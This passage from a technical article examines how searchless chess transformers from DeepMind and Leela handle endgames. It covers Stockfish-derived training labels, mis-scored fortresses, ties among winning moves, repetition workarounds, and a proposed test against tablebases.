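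Leela's strong 2021 network probably plays these two endgames far better than the hand-built ones. Its perfect raw-policy score in KQk and KRk doesn't prove this, however, because the hand-built queen network would have scored just as well on the KQk positions with White to move. Checking how often Leela's chosen move shortens the win would take about 320,000 network evaluations, one for each position in the table above.

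## Transformers that play without search

Leela learns endgames from the results of its own games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead trained a transformer to copy Stockfish's scores (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). The largest version has 270 million parameters and plays without search. Its endgame errors can come from errors in Stockfish's scores or from copying them imperfectly.

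### Learning from 15.3 billion scores

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. These searches would take about 24 years if run one after another.

A formula from Lichess turned each score, in hundredths of a pawn, into a win percentage:

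win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · centipawns))

Ruoss and colleagues then divided the range of win percentages from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 percentage points wide. The network receives a position and a move, and gives each bin a probability. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, averages the bins' win percentages weighted by their probabilities, and plays the move with the highest average. The network has no policy head, so whenever the program plays a wrong move, the network gave that move an average at least as high as that of every correct move.

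The bin probabilities describe uncertainty about Stockfish's score rather than about the result of the game. Unlike Leela's win, draw and loss probabilities, they don't distinguish a dead draw from a position that either side might win.

Each position appears only once in the training data, however many games it occurred in. When Ruoss and colleagues sampled positions as often as they had occurred, the puzzle accuracy of a small version fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. Counting positions once keeps common openings from crowding out endgames, although endings that people rarely reach, or resign before reaching, remain scarce.

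### From a pawn score to a label

The formula gives the following labels.

| Stockfish's score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| +1 | 59.1% |
| +3 | 75.1% |
| +5 | 86.3% |
| +7 | 92.9% |
| +13.2 | 99.2%, where the top bin begins |
| Any forced mate | 100% |

In the fortress that CF-240M correctly evaluated as a draw, Stockfish scored the attacker's position at +7. If Stockfish gave the same score in 50 milliseconds, the training label would be about 93% instead of the correct 50%. A network that reproduced this label exactly would be 43 percentage points too high, and more training on such labels would bring its output closer to the wrong value.

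The formula also labels real wins too low. A score of +3 becomes 75%, halfway between a draw and a win, even when the position is a tablebase win. Monroe and Chalmers put the winning chances at +3 above 99%. The figures probably differ because Lichess uses its formula to measure the accuracy of human play, and people often fail to win with a three-pawn advantage. A network trained on these labels would learn to rate a drawn fortress scored at +7 18 percentage points higher than a won ending scored at +3.

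### The label's error and the network's error

Write t for the tablebase value on the percentage scale (100 for a win, 50 for a draw, 0 for a loss), L for the Stockfish label and v for the network's prediction. Then

t − v = (t − L) + (L − v)

The first term is the label's error and the second is the network's error in copying the label. If the network rates the fortress at 88%, the total gap is −38, with −43 from the label and +5 from the copying, so the copying error brings the network's rating closer to the true value than the label is.

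Making the corresponding split for Leela requires many self-play games to measure the average result from each position. For DeepMind's network, it takes one 50-millisecond Stockfish search per move, so anyone with a tablebase can do it with little computation.

The network can err because it copies Stockfish's labels imperfectly or because the labels are wrong, and the share of each should depend on the kind of position. On 10,000 Lichess puzzles, Stockfish with the settings used for the labels solves 99.8%, while the 270-million-parameter network solves 95.4%, so nearly all of the network's failures there must be copying errors. In fortresses, wrong labels are likely to be the larger source of error.

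Giving Stockfish more time to label positions may not help with puzzles or fortresses. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network on labels that took half a second per move, and its puzzle accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 84.0% for the usual 50-millisecond labels. Stockfish was already solving nearly every puzzle, so there were few errors to correct. In fortresses, Guid and Bratko found that engine scores stay almost the same however deep the search goes. Longer searches should help more in won endings where 50 milliseconds is too short to find the winning plan.

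Some label errors are accidental. Stockfish kept its memory of earlier calculations as it went through the legal moves, so it had less to draw on when scoring the first moves than the later ones. A network that cannot memorise every position will tend to average out these errors, and could end up more accurate than its labels. But it can't average out errors that recur in every similar position, such as fortress scores that are too high.

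When the network's evaluation differs from Stockfish's, the network may be wrong. Chess masters who examined its games found one in which it strongly favored giving up a rook for a knight and rated Black as better. Stockfish rated White as better, and the masters agreed. One move later, the network also rated White as better.

### Ties in won positions

Every score above about +13 falls in the top bin, along with every forced mate. Stockfish reports a mate as a number of moves rather than a score, and Ruoss and colleagues labeled all of them 100%, so a mate in 3 and a mate in 30 have the same label.

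In a game against a human rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter version could have forced mate in three moves with Nh6+, but it played Nd6+, which mates in five. Nd6+ still wins, so it isn't a move error. On the next turn, however, the network again has several moves with nearly equal values. The labels contain no information about which mate is faster, so small prediction errors decide between these moves, and the network may start a different plan.

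Suppose White has a mate in 10 without captures or pawn moves, and the network shortens the mate by one move 60% of the time and lengthens it by one move 40% of the time. The network gains 0.2 moves per turn on average, so the mate takes an average of 50 moves instead of 10, which is the limit under the fifty-move rule.

Ruoss and colleagues added a workaround for play on Lichess. If the network rates its five best moves above 99%, the program checks this with Stockfish and plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. Stockfish then chooses the move, much as a tablebase does for an engine that probes it, so games played with the workaround can't show how well the network finishes won endings by itself.

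The network's Lichess blitz rating was 2895 against humans but 2299 in a separate test mostly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that people resign hopeless positions while programs play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a won game. They add that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, an online critique, discussed these workarounds and questioned the claim of grandmaster-level play. Its author later added that, according to the researchers, unpublished results showed the program was as good as described.

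The same kind of tie can arise in drawn endings. In one game from the paper's appendix, the 270-million-parameter network, apparently playing Black, reached rook against bishop. On move 133 it gave up the rook for nothing, and White's remaining bishop could not force mate. If the position was already a draw, as most endings of this kind are, giving up the rook was not a move error. The labels for moves that kept the rook were probably also close to 50%, so the network had little basis for preferring them. A tablebase could check Black's last 54 moves in this game, all played with six or fewer pieces on the board.

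### A position without a history

The network receives the board, the side to move, castling and en passant rights, the half-move clock and the move number as input. It can therefore learn that a win is in danger as the fifty-move limit approaches. It has no record of earlier positions, so it cannot detect whether a move would repeat a position for the third time.

As a second workaround, the program checks whether a move would complete a threefold repetition and, if so, sets that move's predicted win percentage to 50% before choosing. The program will then avoid the repetition when it is winning and choose it when it is losing. But the check covers only the next move, so an opponent can still steer the game into a repetition that the network can no longer avoid.

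The workaround also depends on the other predictions being right. Suppose an attacker can repeat moves for a draw or try a rook sacrifice that loses. If the network rates the sacrifice at 80%, the program will reject the repetition and lose the game.

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, October 2025) describes another 270-million-parameter network, trained on DeepMind's positions to predict Stockfish's best move instead of scores. The network drew 41% of its 100 bullet games on Lichess, which the paper attributes to its inability to detect repetitions. The paper doesn't give the number of draws by repetition, so 41% is only an upper limit on their share of the games. In a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network drew 5% of its games.

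Ties between moves may have contributed here too. When several moves shared the highest label, DeepMind arbitrarily marked one as the best move in its dataset, so in a position with several forced mates, the network of Mészáros and colleagues may have learned to play a slow one.

### Extra queens and matching bishops

Mészáros and colleagues also tested positions that could arise only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They removed all such positions, about 0.4% of the total, from the training data.

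| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one kind than a game starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Composed boards with 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The two middle sets come from real games and mostly contain positions from late in the game. A test on every legal tablebase position would include many boards unlike any this network trained on, such as the longest known eight-piece win, which has two dark-squared bishops.

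Agreement with Stockfish fell by almost half, but move errors didn't necessarily become twice as common. A player with three queens may have twenty winning moves, and Stockfish picks only one of them. Of the 1,000 boards with extra pieces, 347 had fewer than five legal moves. The player to move was probably losing on many of these, and no move in a lost position can be an error.

In puzzles from the same kinds of positions, however, the network found Stockfish's choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for ordinary puzzles. Each puzzle normally has only one good move, which suggests that much of the disagreement in the other sets came from positions where several moves were about equally good. For boards with seven pieces or fewer, a tablebase could show how many of the disagreements were errors.

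### Leela's transformers

Leela's transformers, like its older networks, learn from self-play results and search visits instead of Stockfish's scores. In their *Chessformer* paper, Monroe and colleagues used games from an April 2024 self-play run in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. Leela therefore wouldn't inherit a label of 93% for a fortress. It could still overrate the fortress if its own games from similar positions usually ended in wins. (If the project had rescored the games, tablebases would have corrected some of those results.)

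Leela-CF, a 191-million-parameter network, can play without search in two ways. It can play its policy head's top move, or it can evaluate the position after every legal move and choose the move with the best evaluation.

| Network and method | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy head | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, value head | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
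| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |

Choosing moves with the value head produces stronger play, partly because the head evaluates some positions much more accurately after the right move than before it. In a puzzle from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which studies an earlier Leela transformer, the value head gave the player to move an 82.3% chance of losing. After the queen sacrifice that forces mate, it gave the same player a 100% chance of winning.

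The ranking could be different in won endgames. If many moves lead to values near 1, playing by the value head results in the same ties as with DeepMind's network. The policy head learned how the search divided its visits between moves, so it may still consistently favor one of the winning moves. Monroe and colleagues don't report how often either method finishes a won endgame.

Unlike DeepMind's network, Leela-CF also receives earlier positions and markers for repetitions. In early experiments, the clock, the repetition markers and the other additional inputs did not noticeably change performance. But such tests cover all phases of the game, so endings that depend on the clock or a repetition would have little effect on the result.

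### Training by searchless play

Leela's policy head imitates a search, even when the network will play without one. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski tried training BT4 to play without search. BT4 played against itself using only its policy head, for 2,000 training steps and about two million positions.

Training compares the value head's estimates before and after each move. If a player's expected score falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after a move, training makes that move less likely. An additional penalty discourages the network from dropping moves that the original BT4 rated as promising.

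This can correct a policy that conflicts with an accurate value head, but it helps less when the value head is wrong about a whole ending. If the value head rates a fortress at 0.9 after every move, the difference between successive values is always about zero. The draw at the end of the game provides a correction, but it reaches earlier positions gradually because each update uses information from only one move ahead.

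Miłosz and colleagues also measured how well BT4 finds forced mates. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move keeps the mate within the required number of moves. The last column of the table divides each success rate by the rate for mates one move shorter. This gives a rough estimate of how often BT4 finds the first move, assuming the remaining positions are as hard as those in the shorter puzzles.

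| Mate in | Solved by BT4 | Estimated success on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer mates therefore require more moves, and their first move is also harder to find. Haque found no simple link between mate length and difficulty for Leela's older raw policy in small endgames. The two results don't conflict, because these puzzles come from ordinary games and a move that misses the mate may still win.

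*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a position where BT4 would miss a mate in one without search. BT4 gave the mating move, Qxh7, a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%.

The new training raised accuracy on mates in four to about 81%, but the best version gained only about 17 Elo points, give or take 8. The training mostly promoted moves that BT4 had already ranked near the top. Its two main versions corrected none of the 390 positions in which BT4 had given the solution a probability below 5%. A drawing trick to which the policy head gives almost no probability would probably be just as hard to teach this way.

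Miłosz and colleagues also dealt with slow finishes during training. The program normally picks moves at random according to their probabilities, but the selection becomes less random as the value head's confidence in the result rises. In an eight-piece rook and knight endgame, BT4 gave the only mating move a probability of 68.7%, so random selection would have missed it almost a third of the time. The value head's confidence was about 99.9%, and the adjustment raised the mating move's probability to practically 100%. This works because the mating move already had the highest probability. If a move that made no progress had been slightly more probable, the adjustment would have made the program choose that move every time.

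In a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions, which raised its accuracy on new puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points. Training only on tablebase positions might likewise improve a network's endgame score while weakening the rest of its play.

### A test with three answers for each move

No published study appears to have compared DeepMind's network or Leela's transformers with tablebases across a set of endgames. DeepMind has released its code, data and trained networks, so the test would be fairly easy to run.

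A good test set would combine random positions from endgames such as KQkr, KRkb and KPkp with positions of seven or fewer pieces from games outside the training data. The half-move clock should start at zero for the random positions. Results should be reported separately for positions with promoted pieces and for positions that also occur in the training data.

Each legal move would then have three values: its tablebase result, the label from Stockfish 16 at 50 milliseconds, and the network's prediction. At 20 legal moves per position, labeling all 1.58 million KQkr positions from Haque's test would take about 18 days on one processor core. A 1% sample would take less than five hours.

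The moves can be compared as in this invented example of 10,000 positions, each with at least one legal move that is an error.

| | Network's move is correct | Network makes a move error |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's top-labeled move is correct | 9,600 | 250 |
| Stockfish's top-labeled move is an error | 60 | 90 |

The network makes 340 errors, and Stockfish is right in 250 of those positions. A perfect copy of Stockfish would still make 150 errors. The network is right and Stockfish wrong in 60 positions, which could be because the network averages out accidental label errors, or because of luck.

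A larger network or more endgame positions might help if most errors fell in the top row, but the labels would need correcting if most fell in the bottom row. Running Stockfish again for ten seconds per move would show how many of its errors came from the short time limit.

Comparing values needs more care because of the formula that converts Stockfish's scores to percentages. A draw is 50% and a win is 100%, so the halfway point is 75%, which corresponds to a score of about +2.98. If only values above 75% count as predicted wins, a won position that Stockfish scores at +2.5 counts as a draw. This is another reason to report the full spread of values.

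The networks should also play out won positions against a defender that uses tablebases. DeepMind's program would have to play both with and without its workarounds. Leela-CF would play without search, once by its policy head and once by its value head. The number of wins within the fifty-move limit and the share of moves that shorten the distance to mate would show how much the ties weaken play.

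Replacing Stockfish's labels with tablebase results in small endgames would correct the labels for fortresses and undervalued wins, but it would also create more ties, because every winning move would be labeled 100%. A label that fell slightly with the distance to mate, such as 99.9% for a mate in 1 and 95% for a mate in 50, could avoid this if the bins were narrow enough. With 128 bins, that range covers only six or seven of them, so many mates of different lengths would still share a bin.
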